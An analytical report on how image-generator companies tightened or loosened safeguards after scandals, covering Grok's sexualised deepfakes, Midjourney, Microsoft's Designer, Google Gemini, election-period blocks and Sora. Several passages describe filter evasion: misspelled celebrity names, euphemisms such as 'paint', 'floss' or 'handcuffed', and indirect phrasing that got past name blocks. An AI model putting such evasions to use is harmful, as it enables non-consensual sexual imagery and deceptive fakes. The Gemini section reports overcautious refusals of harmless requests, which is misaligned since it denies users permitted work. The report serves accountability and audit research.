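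The size of xAI's safety team can be misleading, because the team worked on major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, while separate safety staff at X handled posts. Still, OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on comparable teams, and X's staff struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. Their existing tools didn't help much either, because X usually caught CSAM by comparing images with a database of known ones, and a newly edited photo has no match there. Three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, a few weeks before the edit button appeared.

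Allowing some nudity also makes filtering harder. OpenAI bans sexual images, so a filter can mostly enforce the ban by recognising them. In January 2026, Musk wrote that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" when a user turns on adult content. A filter for this rule must also distinguish real people from imaginary ones and adults from minors, and it will make mistakes on both. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that companies without a hard line face more grey areas.

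Musk and xAI did not answer The Washington Post's questions. xAI and X told the Canadian regulator that they had never intended to generate sexualised deepfakes, and xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. But xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks before the scandal. In that assessment, it mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail but treated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk, and it did not consider that large numbers of users might make them.

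That suggests a company that badly underestimated *H*. Winters instead sees "foreseeable and purposeful choices", and Virginia alleges in a November 2026 lawsuit that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The two explanations overlap, because managers who keep rating the risk as low despite repeated warnings have, in a sense, chosen to underestimate it.

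Ideology is a better rival explanation. From the start, xAI advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems rejected, and Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". Both facts predate the new measure of engagement by a long way. A belief in fewer restrictions can explain why Grok was always permissive, but not why xAI began labelling sexual material in 2025 or wrote characters to keep people talking. The pursuit of engagement explains those changes better.

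### Counting the images

The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. That day, @Grok posted an apology for sharing a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) count 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

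xAI and X blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". Some probably did, but many had no need to. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, found that common words in the image requests included "remove", "bikini" and "clothing". Among all replies that mentioned @Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post.

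The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that Grok had posted roughly 4.6 million images publicly on X, from which the CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000. With the help of AI, the CCDH classified 12,995 of these as sexualised, 101 of which seemed to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gave about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

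Three other counts used different methods, including one by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh that appeared in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026):

| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Realistic people in revealing clothes or sexual situations | 65%, or about 3 million |
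| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, with no claim to be complete | People in minimal attire | 53%, with no estimated total |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Images that @Grok posted | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

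The CCDH's total works out to about 11,400 images an hour and The New York Times' to about 8,300. These estimates and Oh's are reasonably close, given their different definitions and periods.

If the sample was truly random, sampling error would move the total of 3 million by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is proportionally less precise because it rests on just 101 images, and its equivalent range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

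Errors in classification could matter far more, especially for children. If the CCDH's method wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. It could also have missed some children. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to estimate ages, then manually checked the 2% of images that seemed to show someone aged 18 or under. This left 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. If the same share applied to the CCDH's 4.6 million images, the total would be about 7,000. The definitions and dates differ, so this figure can't replace the CCDH's estimate of 23,000, but it shows how uncertain that estimate is.

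The estimate of 3 million also depends on the definition of a sexualized image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the CCDH included any realistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the prompts. Musk's bikini picture would fit, as would a picture of an invented person or one that a user requested of themselves, so we can't tell from the estimate how many images were non-consensual. The estimate also leaves out everything made privately in Grok's app or on its website. When the Canadian regulator asked xAI how many harmful deepfakes its app and website had produced, the company said it had no reliable way to tell.

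### How xAI and X retreated

On 8 January, eleven days after the companies began investigating, X limited image requests to @Grok to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. But Popular AI (2026) points out in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* that a paywall only changes who can request an edit, and the service must still decide which edits to allow. People who didn't want to pay could still use Grok's own app or website. Critics accused Musk's companies of charging for abuse.

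On 14 January, X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use @Grok to edit real people into bikinis or other revealing clothes. xAI gave the Canadian regulator a slightly different timeline, saying it had blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes on 8 January and extended the block to its other services on 14 January.

The data from X partly support xAI's version. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of @Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. A paywall would reduce the number of images but change their content less, unless paying users had very different tastes. This change in content suggests that a filter was working on X by the day of the public announcement.

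The filter was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that creative prompting could also get around the filter.

Reuters tested Grok after X announced its new limits, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Nine reporters submitted prompts designed to resemble real abuse, and Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. Five days later, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, some of which stated that the person had not consented. With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. Services from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests,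 so the technology to recognise them existed.

In their 14 January announcement, X and xAI said, among other things, that they would use geoblocking to stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where such images were illegal, according to Futurism. The Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. Location-based rules also do little to protect the person in the picture, since an American can alter a photo of someone in Britain.

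Other testers found that the app and website remained much looser than X. AI Forensics and WIRED obtained full nudity and sexual acts there, which appears to contradict xAI's statement that the same measures applied everywhere from 14 January. The difference between the public feed and the private app makes commercial sense and fits Liu and colleagues' model of content moderation. Images on X upset other users and are easy for journalists to count, so they harm the company more than images nobody else sees.

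xAI later barred non-paying users from the Imagine section of its own app and website and limited how many images they could make in chat. It also said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The regulator replied that half of an unknown total says little, and concluded in June that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked.

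IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok links that same month and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a politician. Some looked photographic and others were animated. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the prompts WIRED tried, while Gemini refused one and carried out another. The Grok pages had no dates, so some of the images may have been older than the latest filters, and a search for public links cannot show how often Grok refuses. The links disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

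The same investigation contains the best evidence that the filters had some effect. Researchers told WIRED that Grok now seemed to undress fewer real people, and users on forums for AI deepfakes were complaining about stricter moderation. These users had little reason to invent such complaints, since they benefited from the loophole. But in November, Virginia's investigators were still getting inconsistent results, and the company said it adjusted its protections "as abusers change tactics".

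### Did it pay?

Grok gained users during the scandal. Average daily downloads of its app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's rankings into the top ten. Musk boasted that it was reaching first place in one country after another. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the network's history.

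Bier didn't mention the images, and people had other reasons to use X. US forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, and major news usually sends people to social media. Record engagement on X is therefore poor evidence that using Grok to undress people in images attracted users.

Web traffic to Grok also hit a record in January, with 385.7 million visits. Part of this continued an earlier trend, as AIgazine, citing the analytics firm Similarweb, reports that traffic had been growing since October, with direct visits rising from about 200 million to more than 310 million by January. January stands out for its number of new visitors, which AIgazine reports rose 75% from December and exceeded the number of returning visitors for the first time since March 2025.

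The feature or the headlines may have drawn the newcomers. People could request pictures from @Grok on X without the Grok app, which suggests that many downloads came from curiosity. After 8 January, however, people who could no longer use @Grok for free had a reason to download the app, where the rules were looser. Daily figures could help separate the two effects, because jumps with each big news story would point to publicity, while a jump immediately after the paywall would point to the feature. It would also help to know what the new users asked for first and how many returned a month later.

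Many evidently did not become regular users. In January, Grok ranked second among AI chatbot apps by daily users, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). By April it was fifth, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Its daily users fell from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April, and visits to its website fell too. Curious users may have lost interest, tighter limits may have driven away people who wanted sexual images, or rivals may have had better models.

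Grok's growth over a longer period depends on how it is measured. Its share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year, according to data from the analytics firm Apptopia cited by Fortune (2026). But its share of web traffic stayed at around 3% over the year to spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. A flat share still meant more visits because the market was booming, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Yet Gemini's share rose from 7.3% to 26.7% and Claude's from 1.4% to nearly 8%, although both were far stricter than Grok about sexual images, so loose safeguards were not necessary for growth.

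The costs took longer to appear. In May, SpaceX told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok. That is about $177 for each of the CCDH's 3 million images. Some of the money may be for other claims, and many of the images will never lead to a claim, but a company that expected to pay close to $177 per image would have blocked far more of them.

French prosecutors suspect that the uproar over Grok's images served to inflate X's value. The rise in downloads suggests that Musk's companies may have benefited from the scandal, but it doesn't show that anyone planned it. Musk could have posted the bikini picture and boasted about the rankings just because he found the trend funny and welcomed the attention.

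Sexual content seems to have kept some users after the headlines faded. In June 2026, two recent xAI employees told The Information that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, sexual role-play and other adult uses (quoted in Gruber, 2026). People also sent such requests to Grok's coding model because it was cheaper, according to Herald Business. The traffic figure is the two employees' estimate, and it doesn't separate images from chat or depictions of real people from invented ones. Most of the use may be legal and harm nobody.

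If the estimate is even roughly right, it helps to explain why xAI restricted images of real people but not nudes of invented ones. A complete ban on sexual images, like OpenAI's, would put a large part of Grok's traffic at risk. xAI seems to be moving further in the other direction. The episode description for The Information's *Meta Is Building a Prediction Markets App* (2026) says xAI is "doubling down" on image and video generation. The more its business depends on adult content, the more a wrongful refusal costs it, and the harder it will be to add a filter that blocks fake nudes of real people but also blocks some nudes of invented people.

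## How scandals tighten safeguards and how long the tightening lasts

xAI restricted Grok's edits of real people within days of the January 2026 outcry, but it is too early to know whether those limits will last. Midjourney, Microsoft and Google went through their scandals in 2023 and 2024, so they have had time to undo what they did in response. We would expect a company to block more after a scandal and loosen again once the bad publicity fades. Some of the blocks did disappear within a year or so, mostly those that stopped a lot of harmless requests.

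### Midjourney's fake news photos, March 2023

Midjourney released version 5 of its model on 15 March 2023. Earlier versions often drew hands with too many fingers, according to TechRadar's *Midjourney didn’t flinch at fake Trump images*, and the new one drew much more believable people. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, soon made fake pictures of police arresting Donald Trump, who was facing a possible indictment in Manhattan. Millions of people saw them. Pablo Xavier's picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket then fooled many people. US Senator Mark Warner warned developers that they could be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" harms, the Press Herald reported.

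On 28 March, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, suspended the free trials that had given new users 25 images. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Ends Free Trials After Fake AI Images go Viral* (2023) linked the decision to the fakes, and Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season* made the same link a year later. Holz denied the connection. He said in Gizmodo's *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza* that huge numbers of people had been opening throwaway accounts to get free images, and that this, combined with a shortage of graphics chips, was bringing down the service for paying users. He tried restarting the trials with a requirement for an active email address, found this wasn't enough, and stopped them again.

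Holz's denial is convincing. Free users only had access to version 4, so ending the trials could not have stopped anyone from making fakes with version 5. He was also under pressure to show that he was acting against the fakes, and he could easily have presented the end of the trials as a response to them.

The free trials returned on 21 August 2024, almost 17 months later, according to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Launches Website Interface For its AI Image Generator* (2024). The Decoder's *Midjourney launches web interface and restores free trial images* suggests Midjourney may have been responding to a rival's new model, Ideogram 2.0. So the best-known "crackdown" of 2023 was probably an ordinary business decision, and competition may have ended it.

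Midjourney's real response to the fakes was small. It banned Higgins and added "arrested" to its list of forbidden words. The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web* pointed out that users could write "handcuffed" instead, and that Midjourney couldn't keep adding words without making its product much less useful. Banning a word affects a crime writer who wants an illustration of an arrest as much as someone faking the news. Holz told users that "there's an argument to go full Disney or go full Wild West" and that he was struggling to choose a policy.

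Midjourney already had a much firmer block on images of China's president, Xi Jinping, which no viral picture had prompted. Users could make images of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin. In *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*, Stanley-Becker and Harwell quote Holz's 2022 explanation that access for people in China mattered more than other users' ability to make satire. That reason would still apply after news coverage faded.

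Midjourney also changed its written rules when it ended free trials. According to Open Terms Archive, which records changes to companies' terms, its guidelines began to prohibit misleading people about what an image is and where it came from. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still contain a similar rule. Keeping this rule costs the company almost nothing because it doesn't stop the system from generating any images.

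### Microsoft and the Taylor Swift images, January 2024

On 1 December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, told his managers that he had found a way around some of the safeguards on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft's image tools, Designer and Copilot Designer, ran on that model. He also reported the problem through Microsoft's internal security system. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the security staff closed the case the same day and suggested that he contact OpenAI.

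Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no reply. On 14 December, he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. Jones recounts in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024) that his manager soon told him Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the post, and that he did so.

On 24 January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across X. One post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. The news site 404 Media traced the images to the message board 4chan and a Telegram group that used Designer. Members got past its filters by slightly misspelling celebrities' names and describing sexual scenes without sexual words, VentureBeat reports.

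Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within a few hours of the story spreading. Over the next few days it closed the loopholes reporters had described, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. The White House said it was "alarmed", the Columbia Journalism Review noted, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told NBC that "we have to act". Microsoft said it was unclear where the images came from but that it had strengthened its systems "out of extreme caution". Its code of conduct already prohibited such images, so the scandal improved enforcement without changing the policy.

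Jones called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had been worried about, but Microsoft might not have prevented them by listening to him. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated his technique and found that it did not get past their filters. His December letter was also about violent images rather than fake nudes, so he and the Telegram group may have found different weaknesses. Still, Jones's reports had not led to any fix that he could see in almost eight weeks, while press coverage of the Swift images led to one within hours.

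Jones kept testing, and when he entered only the words "car accident", Copilot Designer drew a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. He collected more than 200 troubling images and asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, or at least to warn users and change its Android age rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the same problems (Fortune, 2024). If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed those problems without waiting for a better model.

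On 6 March, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Two days later, The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that Copilot Designer was refusing the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis). It also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, but it still produced images of violent car crashes.

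These fixes were crude. Jones had complained that the model produced disturbing pictures for the innocent prompt "pro choice". Although the fault lay with the model, Microsoft blocked the phrase and warned users that they could lose access if they kept trying, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*. Microsoft's blocks on names could be just as crude. 404 Media found that its Bing image generator blocked requests for Julius Caesar but allowed Caligula and Nero.

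### Google Gemini and the wrong kind of diversity, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. Users soon complained that it gave historical figures the wrong race and refused some ordinary requests. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and an Indian minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, suggested that Gemini might have broken Indian law, according to IANS (2024). *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that Google paused the generation of pictures of people on 22 February. Gemini could still make other pictures. CXOToday's *Google Pauses Images on Gemini* notes that Google promised to release an improved version "soon".

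The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), which attributed the failure to two faults. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity, but the tuning did not allow for requests where a range made no sense, such as a scene from a particular historical period. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and was treating harmless prompts as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

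Google had introduced this tuning partly to avoid a repeat of earlier embarrassments with image generators, including violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people, but it helped cause a different kind of scandal.

The Gemini case shows that clumsy intervention can also cause a rare but large loss, which the cost model attributes only to harmful images. A company that has seen this happen can't assume that a stricter setting is safer for its reputation, particularly on subjects such as race, where politicians and rival executives are watching.

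People had complained partly about refusals, yet Google first responded by refusing every request for a picture of a person. It could do that in a day, but it had to retune and test the model before it could allow such pictures again. Paying users regained the feature in late August 2024, six months after the pause, and most free users in February 2025.

Two weeks after the pause, Jones cited Google to Microsoft's board as a good example because it had taken "immediate action" and its chief executive had addressed the problem directly. OpenAI seems to have learned from the mistake itself. Willison's guess that Gemini inspired OpenAI's founding-fathers test is plausible, since this wasn't an obvious thing to test for before 2024.

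### Blocks for an election

In 2024, image companies also had to prepare for a predictable scandal over election deepfakes. In February, makers of leading image generators signed a voluntary agreement to combat deepfakes meant to deceive voters. Midjourney was the only one that did not sign, according to *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024). In early March, the CCDH published election tests in which Midjourney did worst. By 13 March, Midjourney was blocking prompts that named Biden or Trump.

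Holz described the block on the two candidates' names as temporary. He said he didn't care much about political speech and didn't want to spend all his time policing it. For a company that listed 11 employees, banning two names took far less work than deciding which pictures of the candidates were deceptive. Midjourney told users that the community had voted for the block, according to DIYPhotography's *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president*.

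Midjourney's block on the two names was easy to avoid. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President* (2024) reports that in July, Engadget asked for the president of the United States and received four pictures of Trump. It is unclear whether Midjourney lifted the block after the election. Its written rule against making images for political campaigns or to influence elections was still in force in September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

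Stability AI's election block is much better documented, although the company never announced it. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts and sent them to three companies every week from early August to the end of November. Stability AI blocked almost none of the prompts until late October, when it suddenly began to block about 64% of them, including 96% of those about people on the two presidential tickets. The blocking stopped two weeks after the election.

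Given the timing, Stability AI almost certainly acted because of the election. The block probably helped the company's reputation more than it helped voters, because anyone could still download its older models and run them without filters. StarryAI, another service in the study, ran an altered version of Stable Diffusion XL and blocked no prompts.

OpenAI blocked 15% to 20% of the prompts throughout and rewrote nearly all the others to remove the politician's name. It was applying its existing block on public figures and added nothing special for the final weeks before the vote. It kept the block until four months after the vote.

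### Which changes lasted

| Company and date | Trigger | Time to first change | Layer changed | What the company blocked | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, March 2023 | Fake photos of Trump's arrest | About two weeks at most | List of banned words; one account | Prompts containing "arrested" | Unknown |
| Microsoft, January 2024 | Sexual images of Taylor Swift | Hours | Prompt filter | Misspelled celebrity names, suggestive descriptions | None known |
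| Google, February 2024 | Wrong race in historical pictures; refusals | Less than three weeks after launch | Whole feature | All pictures of people | August 2024 for paying users, February 2025 for most others |
| Microsoft, March 2024 | Jones's letter to the FTC | Two days at most | Prompt filter | A few phrases; children with assault rifles | None known |
| Midjourney, March 2024 | Coming election; CCDH report | Under two weeks from the report | Prompt filter | The names of Biden and Trump | Unknown, but Holz called the block temporary |
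| Stability AI, October 2024 | Coming election | Two weeks before the vote | Prompt filter | Most prompts about candidates | Two weeks after the vote |

Bad publicity explains how fast a company acts, but how long a block lasts seems to depend more on *B*, what the company loses by refusing people who wanted something harmless. Google was turning away everyone who wanted a picture of a person, including teachers and small businesses, while its rivals accepted such requests. Microsoft has little to gain from relaxing its filter on sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, because hardly anyone needs one for a legitimate purpose.

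OpenAI's March 2025 launch supports this explanation. The company dropped its general block on images of public figures, which had also stopped harmless jokes, but kept its ban on sexual images of them. Both decisions involved the same company, date and people, so the difference in treatment probably reflects the content of the images.

A famous victim helps get a company's attention, as the Swift case shows. But fame isn't enough, because Midjourney did very little after fakes of a former president and a pope. It isn't necessary either, since Microsoft's changes in March followed a complaint about images of invented people. The type of image may matter more. A sexual deepfake has an obvious victim, and almost no one defends it, whereas many people found the fake of the Pope in a jacket funny.

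A company acts sooner when the fix is easy, but that doesn't make the change last. Microsoft could block a misspelled name in hours, and Stability AI could remove its election filter just as easily. Google had no easy way to correct Gemini, so a pause it expected to be short went on for months.

Companies with business customers to lose also seem to tighten safeguards more after a scandal. Microsoft and Google sell software to companies that don't want it linked to a scandal, and both made bigger changes than Midjourney, which relies on individual subscriptions. But Microsoft and Google also have shareholders, large legal departments and far more staff, and any of these could explain the difference.

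It is impossible to tell from these scandals whether having a clear culprit affects how companies respond, because in each one the public quickly learned which company's tool to blame. When nobody can identify the generator, no company comes under pressure and there is no response to study. Microsoft acted while still saying the origin of the Swift images was unclear, so a credible accusation may be enough to prompt a response.

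In October 2025, OpenAI quickly blocked Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. The case involved a famous person, an obvious culprit and a cheap fix. OpenAI gave up the Sora app the following spring, before anyone could see whether the block would last.

With so few cases, the pattern is only a reasonable guess. These scandals are well known because they attracted press coverage, which also seems to have made the companies act. A fair sample would include complaints that had no effect, like those about most of the images Jones collected. The evidence that narrow blocks last is weaker than the evidence that broad ones don't, because few people would notice if Microsoft quietly dropped a phrase from its list, while millions notice when Gemini starts drawing people again.

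Regular testing would help with both problems. In Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, Shapiro recommends continuing public-interest audits of the big services, and his team's election study shows why a single test isn't enough. Someone who tested Stability AI in mid-October 2024 would have concluded that it let users create images of almost any politician, but would have reached the opposite conclusion using the same prompts a week or two later.

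## How rights holders and performers obtained stricter filters

A film studio can keep up the pressure for years by suing, whereas bad publicity usually fades. Studios and famous performers have also obtained changes without going to court. OpenAI made changes within days in 2025 and the Chinese company ByteDance did so within weeks in 2026, but Midjourney chose to fight.

### What a studio has that a private victim lacks

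Suppose one person uses an image generator to draw Darth Vader and another uses it to make a fake nude of a classmate. Disney can show that it owns Darth Vader, tell the generator's developer exactly what to block, and search social media for images that get past the filter. The classmate may never find out which company's tool made the picture, and may not own the copyright in the original photo, which normally belongs to the photographer.

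US copyright law also lets owners claim statutory damages without proving any financial loss. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner generally must have registered the work beforehand, which is routine for studios but not for individuals with personal photos.

These awards depend on the number of works copied, not the number of pictures generated. A company that wilfully copied characters from 100 films could owe up to $15 million whether its users made a thousand pictures or a million. Blocking 99% of attempts might therefore reduce the award only a little, which gives a company a reason to block a popular character completely.

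In the cost model, studios raise *H*, the company's loss from a harmful image, by making it more likely that someone traces the image and complains. If their lawyers raised *H* from $1 to $10 while *B*, the cost of a wrongful refusal, stayed at 5 cents, the company's best threshold for blocking a request would fall from about 4.8% to 0.5%.

In September 2025, Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, the largest AI copyright settlement up to then, according to Wallis (2025). The case concerned pirated books that Anthropic had used to train language models, so it does little to clarify who is liable for a generated picture. Still, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley cited it when he warned that OpenAI's new video generator would invite lawsuits, as The Economic Times reported in *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025).

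Unlike victims of nudification, studios can also sell licences to AI companies. Fans want to make pictures of famous characters, and a licensed company can let them do so without fear of a lawsuit. But a licence for Mickey Mouse is worth little if the generator already draws him without one, so a studio has to get the filter before it can charge for an exception.

### Sora 2 changes its rules in three days

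OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing the results. About a week earlier, the company had started telling studios and talent agencies that their works could appear unless they opted out, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Tech World BD's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Uses Copyrighted Content by Default* (2025) noted that OpenAI already treated still images this way.

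Disney opted out early. However, OpenAI would not accept a blanket opt-out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, and users were soon making videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario, including one of SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech. Some talent agencies accused OpenAI of misleading them. OpenAI had told some rights holders that they would need to opt out and others that they would not, according to reporting that Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* summarises.

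In *Sora update #1* on 3 October, Sam Altman promised owners "more granular control" over their characters, including the choice to block them entirely, and said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their use. He compared the new controls to the opt-in rule that Sora already had for real people, but did not say that OpenAI would block every character until its owner agreed. OpenAI planned to test different approaches in Sora and then apply them "consistently across our products", which would include its image generator.

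OpenAI's stated rules gave real people stronger protection from the start. Reuters reported before the launch that Sora would not show recognisable public figures without their permission. Users could authorise the use of their own likeness by uploading a video of themselves, which OpenAI called a "cameo". Some users still generated the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

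On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and three organisations representing talent agents published a joint statement. In it, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI's existing policy already forbade the videos, so the company did not need a new one for Cranston.

Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. exposed a different gap, since dead people can't record cameos. OpenAI paused depictions of King and let the estates of historical figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*.

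| Who or what appears | Rule at launch | What OpenAI changed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Promised owners finer control, similar to an opt-in |
| Living people | Blocked unless they opted in | Kept the rule and strengthened enforcement |
| Historical figures | Generally allowed | Paused King and let estates request blocks |

Rights holders very probably caused the stricter rule on characters. Altman named both users and rights holders as sources of feedback, but users had little reason to ask for fewer characters. OpenAI had also considered the question before launch and chosen the looser rule, so it wasn't correcting an oversight.

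It is less clear whether OpenAI expected to keep the opt-out for long. Futurism argues that the promise of famous characters helped Sora reach the top of Apple's App Store. If so, OpenAI had gained much of the benefit before it tightened its rules. The agencies' complaints of being misled would fit a launch planned this way, but they fit a rushed launch equally well.

The union also objected to the opt-out itself. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). The argument applies more strongly to private individuals, who have no staff to search for them.

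### The Disney agreement and the end of Sora

In December 2025, Disney agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), Disney was to receive stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) and no cash licensing fee. Disney had opted out of Sora about ten weeks earlier, before it had something to gain from taking part.

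The plan lasted less than four months. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, and the two companies wound down their partnership. The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026) reported that they had never finalised the deal and that no money had changed hands. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI set 26 April as the last day for Sora's app and website and 24 September for its API.

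OpenAI reportedly wanted to move resources to more profitable work, so the collapse is poor evidence about whether licensing can succeed. OpenAI also gave up the product in which it had planned to test the character controls Altman promised, and it is unclear how many of those controls it carried over to still images in ChatGPT.

### The suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, in the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, gives the example of a user who types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, meaning it copies and distributes their characters itself, and of secondary infringement, meaning it is responsible for copying by its users. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September over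 characters such as Superman and Batman.

The studios allege that Midjourney already used technical measures to block violence and nudity and could have used similar ones to block their characters. If a court agrees, Midjourney will find it hard to argue that filtering was impossible. The studios could also use its inaction as evidence that any infringement was wilful, which would raise the maximum award for each work from $30,000 to $150,000.

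Midjourney's history supports part of the allegation. By the time of the suit it had blocked Xi Jinping's name, the word "arrested" and the names of two presidential candidates, so it could surely have blocked "Darth Vader". Blocking a description of a tall man in a black helmet and cape is harder. Midjourney's block on Trump failed when a reporter asked for the president of the United States. To avoid the same problem, a filter for characters would need to check the finished picture.

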